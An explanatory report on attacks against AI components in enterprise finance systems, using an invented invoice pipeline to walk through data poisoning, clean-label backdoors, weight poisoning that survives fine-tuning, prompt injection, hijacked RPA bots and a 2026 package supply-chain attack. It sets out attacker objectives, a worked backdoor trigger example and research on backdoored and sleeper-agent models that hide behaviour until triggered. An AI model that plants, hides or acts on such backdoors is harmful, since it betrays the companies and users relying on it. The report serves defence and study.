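# Security threats to AI components in enterprise systems: poisoned models, adversarial inputs and hijacked automation bots

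## Where does AI sit in back-office systems, and what can an attacker reach?

Back-office systems are the programs a company uses for internal work such as accounting, payments, purchasing, payroll and personnel records. Many now contain AI components, which are trained models that do one job within a larger system, such as reading a scanned document, sorting text into categories, scoring a transaction for fraud or answering an email. Software robots often act on the models' output and enter the results in other applications, as a clerk would. An attacker who wants a company's money or data can target the models, the robots, or the ordinary software and passwords around them.

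The example throughout is an invented company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month by e-mail. A vision component extracts the supplier, amount, date and bank account from each scan or PDF. A text classifier assigns an account code, such as the one for office supplies or legal fees. A fraud model then scores the invoice, and invoices with high scores go to a clerk. A bot types the data into the accounting system and releases payments under 5,000 euros without a person's approval. A language model handles suppliers' queries, which are mostly about when they will be paid. Clerks correct the mistakes they notice, and once a month the company uses the corrections to retrain the vision component, the classifier and the fraud model.

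The 5,000-euro limit caps the loss on a single payment but not the total loss. An attacker who wants to steal 100,000 euros without human review needs 21 invoices just under the limit, about 0.2% of a month's post.

### Training and inference

In training, an algorithm goes through examples that already carry the right answer (the label) and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until the model's answers come close to the labels. For the text classifier an example is an old invoice line x together with the account code y that a bookkeeper gave it. If f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L measures how wrong an answer is, training looks for the θ that makes the average error over n examples small:

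(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

During inference, the parameters θ stay fixed, and the model computes f_θ(x) for each new invoice x. Nobody has written a rule that puts toner under office supplies, and a reviewer cannot find one by reading the parameters as she would read program code. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev (2025) even calls scanning a model's weights meaningless, because the weights alone reveal nothing about how the model will behave.

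Monthly retraining connects deployment back to training. An invoice that arrives in March, and that a clerk corrects, becomes a training example in April, so anyone who can send an invoice has some influence, however slight, on next month's model. Real systems have the same loop. NIST (2026), a draft outline of security controls for predictive models, has two example cases, one of which is a recruitment system that scans candidates' CVs, predicts who will succeed, automates the first screening and then updates the model after interviews and hires. The outline treats maintenance as a third stage alongside training and deployment, which seems right for a model that changes every month.

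A vendor trained the language model on far more text than the company could collect, and the company writes only the model's standing instructions, called the system prompt. At inference, the application joins the system prompt, the supplier's e-mail and any records it has looked up into a single text and passes it to the model.

### Bots, service accounts and orchestrators

A robotic process automation (RPA) bot need not contain a model. The Office of Inspector General at the US General Services Administration (GSA) describes bots as rules-based software that imitates a person at a computer by copying data, filling in forms and signing into applications. Such a bot learns nothing, so an attacker cannot poison it, but it will enter a wrong bank account number just as it would a correct one.

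In an AI workflow, by contrast, a language model's output decides or shapes the next action. The company's invoice line is a mixed case because the bot's steps are fixed, but models supply the values it types and a model's score determines whether a clerk sees the payment. The supplier-query model is a clearer example because it chooses, for each e-mail, whether to send an answer, look up a record or open a ticket for the accounts team.

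In the products of UiPath, a large RPA vendor, an AI-driven process runs under the same kind of account and permissions as an ordinary bot despite this difference, according to UiPath's *Setting up robot account access*. It uses a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide* recommends UiPath's version, the robot account, for back-office processes that should not be any particular user's responsibility, and for "highly privileged operations that need credentials". The example company's bot needs the rights to both post invoices and release payments, a combination many finance departments would not give one clerk.

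A bot's access rights can also extend further than intended. UiPath's orchestrator sorts processes and resources into folders, and a robot account with a role in a parent folder holds that role in every subfolder, where administrators cannot remove it. An administrator who assigns the invoice bot to a folder named Finance may therefore also give it access to a payroll subfolder.

The orchestrator is the central server that stores, schedules and starts the bots, and it often holds their credentials. UiPath lets customers keep these in the orchestrator's own database or in an external vault. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) reports that orchestration platforms commonly put the credential vault, the engine that evaluates expressions inside a workflow, and the part that runs the workflow in one process or one trust domain. Its example is n8n, an automation platform with more than 230,000 user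 organisations, where a single key encrypts the stored credentials for every connected system. An attacker who can run code in the n8n process gets the key and therefore all the credentials. An external vault takes the passwords out of the orchestrator's database, but the orchestrator must still be able to fetch them.

### Who can influence which part

Potential attackers fall into four groups. An outsider is anyone who can email the invoice address. A supplier has a record in the accounting system and a payment history, and learns whether the company paid each invoice. An insider may be a clerk, a data scientist or the orchestrator's administrator. A vendor provides a model, a software library or the RPA platform.

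| Part of the pipeline | Outsider | Supplier | Insider | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and vision component | Sends any file, perhaps in a supplier's name | Controls layout and image of genuine invoices | Swaps or forwards files | Provides the model and the libraries that open files |
| Text classifier | Chooses the wording of a forged invoice | Chooses wording, month after month | Changes the list of codes | Provides the pre-trained model |
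| Fraud model | Chooses amounts and dates | Builds up a harmless history first | Knows the thresholds | Provides the model and its updates |
| Language model for queries | Writes an e-mail that the model takes in | Writes e-mails and also documents on file | Edits the system prompt and reference documents | Trains and hosts the model |
| Corrections and retraining | Only through invoices that clerks correct | The same, but repeatedly | Enters false corrections | Provides the training code |
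| Bot and orchestrator | Needs a stolen login or a software flaw | Supplies the values the bot types | Alters a process or reuses a credential | Ships updates |

The upper rows are open to strangers because the system exists to take in strangers' documents. A trust boundary is a point where data pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and the mailbox is the obvious example. The boundary in front of the bot is easier to miss because by then the invoice has become a set of fields with a low fraud score, and nothing in those fields shows that an unknown sender wrote it. *Weird Machine Compositors* calls this "trust laundering". Each processing step strips away the sign that the data came from outside, until the data drive an action that uses the company's own credentials.

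### The NIST scheme

The usual vocabulary for attacks on models comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. It is voluntary guidance. NIST planned to update it yearly, but in October 2026 NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still built on the March 2025 edition. (The project's title follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".) The March 2025 edition's dedicated section on agents, which are language models that carry out actions through tools, is less than a page long and is probably the most out of date.

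The scheme first divides AI systems into predictive models, which return a category or a number, and generative models, which produce content such as text or images. In the example, the vision component, the classifier and the fraud model are predictive, and the model that answers suppliers is generative. The division depends on the kind of model rather than its job, and Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can do predictive tasks too. If the company replaced its vision component with a general-purpose model that takes in images and text, the invoice reader would have the weaknesses of a generative model even though its place in the pipeline stayed the same.

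Within each type, the scheme sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. There are three main goals:

- **Availability:** the attacker keeps others from getting timely and reliable service. Someone might send files that take so much computing time that real invoices wait, or spoil the training data until the classifier is useless.
- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the model produce the answer he wants, for instance a low fraud score for a forged invoice.
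- **Privacy:** the attacker extracts restricted information, whether about the training data, the model itself or records it can consult. Security staff would normally call much of this confidentiality. A supplier who gets the language model to quote a competitor's prices has done it.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the model's use. For example, a stranger might use the supplier-query model to write scam letters. Attacks with the three older goals are likely to cost an accounts department more.

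The list of attacker access for predictive models has six entries. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", restricts the attacker, who can supply a training example but cannot choose its label. This fits a dishonest supplier, since the supplier writes the invoice and a clerk writes the correction. The list for generative models has four entries. Only resource control, the ability to change a document, web page or other source that the model will read while running, has no counterpart in the predictive list.

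A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. An outsider starts as a black-box attacker, and so does a supplier, though the supplier has years of paid and rejected invoices to learn from. A former analyst who remembers which features the fraud model uses, but has no copy of its parameters, is a gray-box attacker. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to normal users. They describe white-box tests mainly as a way to measure a system against the worst case, so a white-box result is not an estimate of what a random fraudster will manage.

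The four attacks that matter most for the invoice system differ in what the attacker changes. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the company then trains its model on them. *Model poisoning* changes the model directly, either its parameters θ or the file that holds them. Vassilev and colleagues find it most prevalent in the supply chain and in federated learning, where many parties train one model together and send in updates. An *adversarial input* changes only x, the invoice under inspection, so that a correctly trained model gets it wrong. A *backdoor* combines two kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, during training and must later put the same pattern into an input.

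*Prompt injection* is an attack on generative AI. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a supplier's e-mail can work as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document or page that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The two are hard to tell apart when a model answers e-mail from anyone.

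### Hijacked bots without a model

An attacker with the bot's password can skip all of this by logging into the accounting system as the bot and releasing a payment without passing an invoice through the fraud model. The NIST scheme deliberately omits this case because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

Bot programmes have plenty of ordinary weaknesses of this kind. UiPath's *Unattended automation* notes that bots running on dedicated machines with no user present require elevated permissions and credentials. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found that the agency had no process for removing the access of retired bots, so they could still get into its systems. The programme's managers had also dropped or modified security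 requirements that they were not meeting. The report described exposure rather than a break-in, but an attacker could have used those logins without any knowledge of machine learning.

The remedies also differ. An administrator can delete a retired bot's account in an afternoon, which closes that way in. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and many defences are in use because they have appeared to work so far.

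## How does poisoned training data change what a model does?

The invoice company retrains three of its models on clerks' corrections, so an outsider who gets a few examples of his own into the training set can change the models' later answers.

### Kinds of poisoning

*Indiscriminate poisoning* is an attack on availability that makes a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures because accuracy falls sharply.

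*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers for a few inputs the attacker picked in advance, such as the next invoice from one firm, and leaves its other answers unchanged. A variant targets a whole subpopulation, such as all invoices from small building firms. A *backdoor* makes the model give the wrong answer on any invoice that contains the attacker's trigger.

*Clean-label poisoning* is a method an attacker can use for any of these purposes. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term when a human judge would find every poisoned example correctly labelled. A dirty-label attacker also changes the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, but they suit a dishonest supplier, who does not control the labels.

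### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let D be the company's clean training examples and P the attacker's poisoned ones. The attacker looks for the P that solves

max over P of A(θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) = arg min over θ of Σ L(f_θ(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

At the inner level of the problem, the company trains in the usual way and arrives at the parameters θ\*(P) that best fit the mixed data. At the outer level, the attacker chooses P so that this training produces a model that serves his goal, and A measures how well it does so. For indiscriminate poisoning, A is the average error on legitimate invoices. For targeted poisoning, it is the probability of the wrong answer on the chosen invoice. For a backdoor, it is the share of invoices with the trigger that get the wrong answer, minus a penalty for any accuracy lost on the others. A clean-label attack also requires every label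 in P to be the one an honest clerk would give.

Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation, because each candidate P requires another training run, and it requires knowledge that few attackers have. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early work on the problem, assumed an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. It acknowledged that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could use a substitute data set from the same source. An attacker who knows even less can flip labels, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that ruining a model this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. A backdoor can require much less poisoned data.

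### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the fraud model is a naive Bayes filter. It starts with the odds that an invoice is legitimate and multiplies them by one factor for each phrase in the invoice. The factor is the share of legitimate training invoices that contain the phrase, divided by the share of fraudulent ones that do. Add-one smoothing adds one to each count so that a phrase missing from one class does not produce a zero.

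The filter has 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 fraudulent invoices to learn from. Fifty of the legitimate ones are harmless invoices from the attacker, and all fifty contain an unusual phrase that appears nowhere else. The factor for the phrase is

[(50 + 1) / (1,000 + 2)] ÷ [(0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2)] = 51

Later the attacker sends a forged invoice containing the same phrase. Without the phrase, the filter would assign the invoice a 95% probability of fraud, so the odds of "legitimate" would be 5 to 95, or 1/19. The phrase multiplies those odds by 51, to about 2.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 73% that the invoice is legitimate.

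This is a clean-label backdoor, with the phrase as the trigger. A clerk could inspect all fifty invoices and find nothing wrong, because they are harmless. Nineteen of them would have been enough to give the forged invoice a slightly better than even chance of being accepted.

More honest invoices would not have helped the company. With 10,000 invoices of each kind and the same fifty from the attacker, the factor is still 51, because the larger totals cancel and no honest invoice contains the phrase. A test on honest invoices would not reveal the problem either, because they lack the phrase.

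### How corrections let the attacker in

The fifty invoices must enter the training set labelled "legitimate". A supplier can arrange this by making real deliveries and sending honest bills that the fraud model finds slightly suspicious. The model refers each bill to a clerk, who finds it in order and releases it, and the release is added to the training data as a correction. If clerks make 500 corrections a month, five invoices from the attacker are only 0.05% of the invoices received that month but 1% of the new training examples. At that rate, the attacker gets all fifty into the training set in ten months.

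The same loop can undo the attack if clerks catch the forgeries. Each forged invoice they mark as fraud raises the phrase's count among fraudulent invoices. The factor drops from 51 to about 26 after one catch and to about 17 after two, which brings the forged invoice's probability of fraud back up to 53%. But if a company retrained on every paid invoice instead of on corrections alone, each unnoticed forgery would increase the factor.

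Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they list all involve services that kept updating their models on new input. Attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, someone submitted many similar variants of one ransomware family until the service misclassified the family. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than 24 hours. Detectors in industrial plants have the same weakness, since operators often retrain them on recent sensor data as the plant gradually changes.

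### SpamBayes and BadNets

One of the first demonstrations was a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack messages contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned these messages as spam, so it came to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues also built a focused version that kept a victim from receiving specific emails, which a bidder for a contract might use to block a competitor's offer.

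SpamBayes worked on word counts, much like the toy filter. In 2017, Gu and colleagues showed with BadNets that neural networks for images have a similar weakness. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The network learned to connect the patch with that class and then misclassified any image that carried it. Fendley and colleagues mention stickers that the attackers placed digitally on pictures of stop signs. For the invoice company's vision component, the patch might be a small stamp in the corner of a scan that makes the component read the wrong bank account. BadNets needs false labels, so the attacker would probably be an insider or a contractor who trains the model, although later researchers built clean-label versions, which leave the labels correct.

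### The 250-document study

Developers train language models on billions of words from the public web. Most studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could succeed with a fixed number of documents instead.

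The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They trained each combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

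Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when each next word is hard to predict. The text was already visibly damaged when perplexity was 50 higher with the trigger than for the same prompts without it. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

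A second experiment used a trigger that switches the output from English to German. To save money, the team resumed training an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch worked less well than spreading the same number across several batches. They guess that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

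Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

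The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only if the training settings stay the same. The learning rate sets how far each example moves the parameters. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting it 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of training also mattered, and a long stretch of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples brought success close to zero.

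The 250-document result does not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. It concerns gibberish, which is easy to teach and of little use to an attacker, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a safe assistant. In a small test, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost removed it from Pythia, though the defender already knew that the hidden behaviour involved German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the study as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model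 to smuggle out data.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) partly explains why so few poisoned examples are enough, using a model small enough to solve exactly. In a simple linear classifier, the trigger's strength must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times stronger. Neural networks also learn which features of the input to use, and the poisoned examples train them to detect the trigger. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times stronger. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of π, which makes it hard to notice. The proof covers only a single artificial neuron and idealised data, but experiments on three standard image sets showed the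 same gap between linear classifiers and neural networks.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up from October 2026, examines the missing step from a poisoned web page to a finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

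The experiment used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's own staff would type in their normal work. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, measured after all the clean training.

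| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor from the first stage of training can survive the later stages, and larger models were more vulnerable among the sizes tested. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), and the poisoned models almost never issued the command in response to ordinary requests.

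However, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack used roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, success with the rare string fell to 1.4% in a single training run. That may be enough for an attacker who gets thousands of chances. The near-constant number of documents in Souly's experiments seems to hold for a given behaviour under given conditions, and implanting a useful behaviour that survives post-training takes far more documents than making a model produce gibberish.

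Some papers overstate how well backdoors survive further training. Hu and colleagues cite Souly's study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues expressly said they had not shown this. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), whose experiment made a language model misclassify security alerts, says that continued training on clean data is not enough to remove a backdoor, but in Souly's experiments it sometimes was. Whether a backdoor survives probably depends on how the attacker planted it and on what the later training covers.

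Poisoned data reaches real training sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of tools that people use to sabotage AI companies' web crawlers. It found one page from Nepenthes, a maze of junk pages for crawlers, in FineWeb, the public dataset that Hu and colleagues used for their training runs. One junk page does no harm, but a serious attacker would use the same route.

### What defences on the training data miss

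**Provenance records** show where each example came from, who labelled it and when. The company could use them to catch an insider who edits labels afterwards, but not to detect the fifty harmless invoices, because a real supplier sent those and a real clerk approved them, so every entry would be true. The records are more useful after an attack is discovered, when the company can trace it to the supplier, delete his invoices and retrain. For web text, even a correct record may mislead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who place their text on ordinary websites through features open to third parties. In that case, the name of a respectable site is little evidence of who wrote the text. The company also needs records for the models and reference documents it gets from others.

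Filters look for training examples that seem unusual or harmful. RONI, a method from Nelson and colleagues, leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training data. This makes sense against indiscriminate poisoning, but a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on clean data, so RONI is unlikely to detect it. Other filters look for clusters or outliers in the model's internal representation of the data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these work best when the poisoned share is fairly large, and two well-known ones failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found conditions under which a backdoor works without leaving the kind of trace that such spectral methods look for.

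Filters for general quality can miss poison that looks like normal text or code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0% of the archived maze pages. But code from another sabotage tool, Poison Fountain, looked normal and passed a filter for programming data 93.6% of the time, although 66.5% of the audited code had defects. Hu and colleagues' best poison was also ordinary prose, which stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. It worked far better than fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, and was harder for a filter to recognise. They conclude that checking an agent's actions before it carries them out is a more practical defence than filtering.

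Filters also remove good data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources that contained no poison, and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. *SAGE* (2026) does better, but the defender must first find and confirm a few poisoned examples. In several image attacks, two were enough for it to find most of the rest, though it also removed about 180 to 220 clean images. That loss rose to between 1,500 and 2,200 when the set of clean examples used for comparison was less balanced.

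Vassilev and colleagues, citing work by Khaddaj and others, report that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. An honest supplier who prints the same odd slogan on fifty invoices produces the same counts as the attacker in the toy example, and differs from the attacker only in what they intend to send next.

**Robust training** limits how much a few examples can influence the model. In the toy filter, the company could add ten to each count instead of one. The factor for the phrase would fall from 51 to 60/10 = 6, and the filter would still give the forged invoice a 76% probability of fraud. But a phrase that appears in fifty real frauds and no legitimate invoices would also lose most of its weight, so the filter would learn to recognize new frauds more slowly. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves a similar trade-off for a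 training penalty that makes models less sensitive to small changes in the input. The penalty weakens backdoors but unavoidably reduces how well the model can fit the data.

Some training methods guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. The trainer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If each example can enter only one part, a poisoned example can change at most one vote. With 50 models and a vote of 45 to 5, 19 poisoned examples cannot overturn the majority, whatever they contain, but 50 could. Each model would also have only 40 of the 2,000 invoices to learn from.

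**Limiting each source's share of the training data** is a direct defence against the supplier who sends invoice after invoice. A cap of ten training examples per supplier would reduce the factor in the toy filter to 11, and the filter would still give the forged invoice a 63% probability of being fraudulent. The attacker would need five supplier accounts to get back to fifty examples, which is an obstacle only if the company checks new suppliers. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because one per cent of a 100,000-example fine-tuning set is 1,000 examples, more than ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to teach GPT-3.5-turbo its German trigger.

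A smaller share of poisoned data is not always safer. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean data strengthened the poison's effect. The models were trained on sequences of numbers, and the poisoned sequences passed on a tendency to answer in German. In one series, a model trained only on poisoned sequences answered in German at most 2.0% of the time, and mixing in clean sequences could raise that rate. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, since general instruction data on its own gave 0%. Training on mostly poisoned data was also close to unstable in that series, so the settings may explain part of the effect. Invoices resemble one another too, so a company that relies on dilution should test it on its own data.

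## What if the model, software library or reference document was tampered with before it arrived?

The invoice company has some control over its own training examples, but it did not make everything its system depends on. It downloaded the pre-trained text model behind its classifier, its developers install free libraries from public registries, and its language model answers suppliers using an archive that many people have written. An attacker can tamper with any of these without breaking into the company.

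### Model files that run code

Loading a model can run an attacker's code. Developers long saved models made with the PyTorch library in pickle, a Python format that stores a list of operations for rebuilding an object in memory. One of those operations can call a function by name, so an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the server. The commands run as the file loads, before the model processes any input, and with all the permissions of the account that opened it.

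A safetensors file contains only a header, which lists the name, type and size of each array of parameters, and the numbers themselves, so a program that reads it has nothing to execute. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch also blocks calls to arbitrary functions by default when it loads a pickle file. Older versions had the same restricted mode, but a flaw in it let attackers run code anyway.

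Sites where developers share models scan pickle files for dangerous calls, but the scanners have gaps. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attacker had deliberately broken the files. The scanner was designed for intact files, but Python carries out a pickle file's operations in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage.

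### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A model in a safe format may still have a backdoor in its parameters. The company fine-tunes its downloaded text model on its own invoice lines, which might overwrite the backdoor. However, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) shows how an attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

Let L_P be the attacker's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and L_FT the loss the company will minimise in fine-tuning. One fine-tuning step of size η moves the parameters by −η∇L_FT, so it changes the attacker's loss by about

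−η · ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

If the product of the two gradients is negative, the step raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore looks for parameters that minimise

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The result is a model in which the company's training and the backdoor pull in compatible directions. The attacker does not need the company's invoices, since a public data set for a similar task can stand in for them. The approximation holds only for small steps, however, and long training on very different data may still remove the backdoor.

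*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested larger language models that had learned to write insecure code or a hostile phrase when a trigger was present. The backdoors persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour, especially in the largest models. Given these findings and the mixed results on clean retraining in the previous section, fine-tuning is a poor substitute for knowing where a model came from.

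### Signatures and backdoor scans

To sign a model, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The company recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. A match shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. However, the signature will also be valid if the developer trained the model on poisoned data or if an attacker signed the file with a stolen key. The company can also record the fingerprint of the model it tested and refuse to load any other, which would catch an insider who swaps the fraud model on the server.

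Backdoor scanners examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes one that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training text. It then tries those pieces as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. Vassilev's objection to scanning weights applies less here, because the scanner runs the model instead of just reading its parameters.

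The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The scanner is less reliable when the hidden behaviour can take many forms, as insecure code does. It also requires the model's files, so the invoice company could not use it on the language model that its vendor hosts.

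When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one in 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of them with 2% false alarms. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about 21 alarms, and on average fewer than one would be real. A company that scans only the two or three models it intends to use can investigate every alarm or choose another model.

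### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

Installing one software library usually installs many others, and some run code during installation. On 11 May 2026 attackers began publishing malicious versions of packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and then on PyPI, its Python counterpart. Wiz (2026), a cloud security company, attributes this wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

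The wave began with TanStack, a family of free components for web applications, one of which has about 12 million downloads a week. The attacker did not need to steal a publishing password. TanStack's own account of the incident, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes a chain of three weaknesses:

1. A stranger proposed a change to the code. An automated job that measures the software's size ran the proposed code within TanStack's own project, without anyone's approval.
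2. The code placed altered files in a cache, where TanStack's automated jobs keep downloaded files for reuse. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the altered files remained.
3. About eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the altered files. Their code took a short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

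The attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The malware collected logins for cloud services, code repositories and credential vaults. It spread by finding other packages that each victim maintained and publishing infected versions of them. *Responding to the Latest Mini-Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* (Frazier, 2026) reported at least 235 affected packages on the two registries, 65 of them UiPath's, while other counts were closer to 170.

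The UiPath packages included a command-line tool, a kit for building agents and a tool for the orchestrator. A developer who builds the invoice bot might well install them on a computer that also holds credentials for the orchestrator. On 12 May OSV's *MAL-2026-3572* (2026), a record for one of these packages in a public vulnerability database, advised treating any computer with the package installed as fully compromised. A day later, Wiz reported that a bug stopped the malware in the UiPath and Mistral npm packages from working. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) confirms this for the company's own packages, whose installer referred to a file that did not exist. UiPath's npm users therefore seem to have escaped because of the attacker's mistake, although they could not have known this on the first day.

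Mistral's Python client had no such bug. According to Mistral AI, version 2.4.6 was available for roughly three hours and began stealing credentials as soon as a program on a Linux computer imported it. The attackers also published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. If the invoice company had installed that version to protect its supplier-query model, it would have put a credential stealer on the same server. Frazier points out that an automated scan will not trigger the theft if it installs such a package without importing it.

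Wiz found that on some developers' computers, the malware kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and tried to delete the user's files if someone revoked it. Revoking the token, the usual first response to such a theft, could therefore do more damage unless the developer had already removed the monitoring program.

### Why valid provenance did not reveal the tampering

Build provenance is a signed record of which build service produced a package, from which source code and by which procedure. The malicious TanStack packages had valid, accurate provenance because the attacker's code had run inside the real release job. The record listed the right project, procedure and build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

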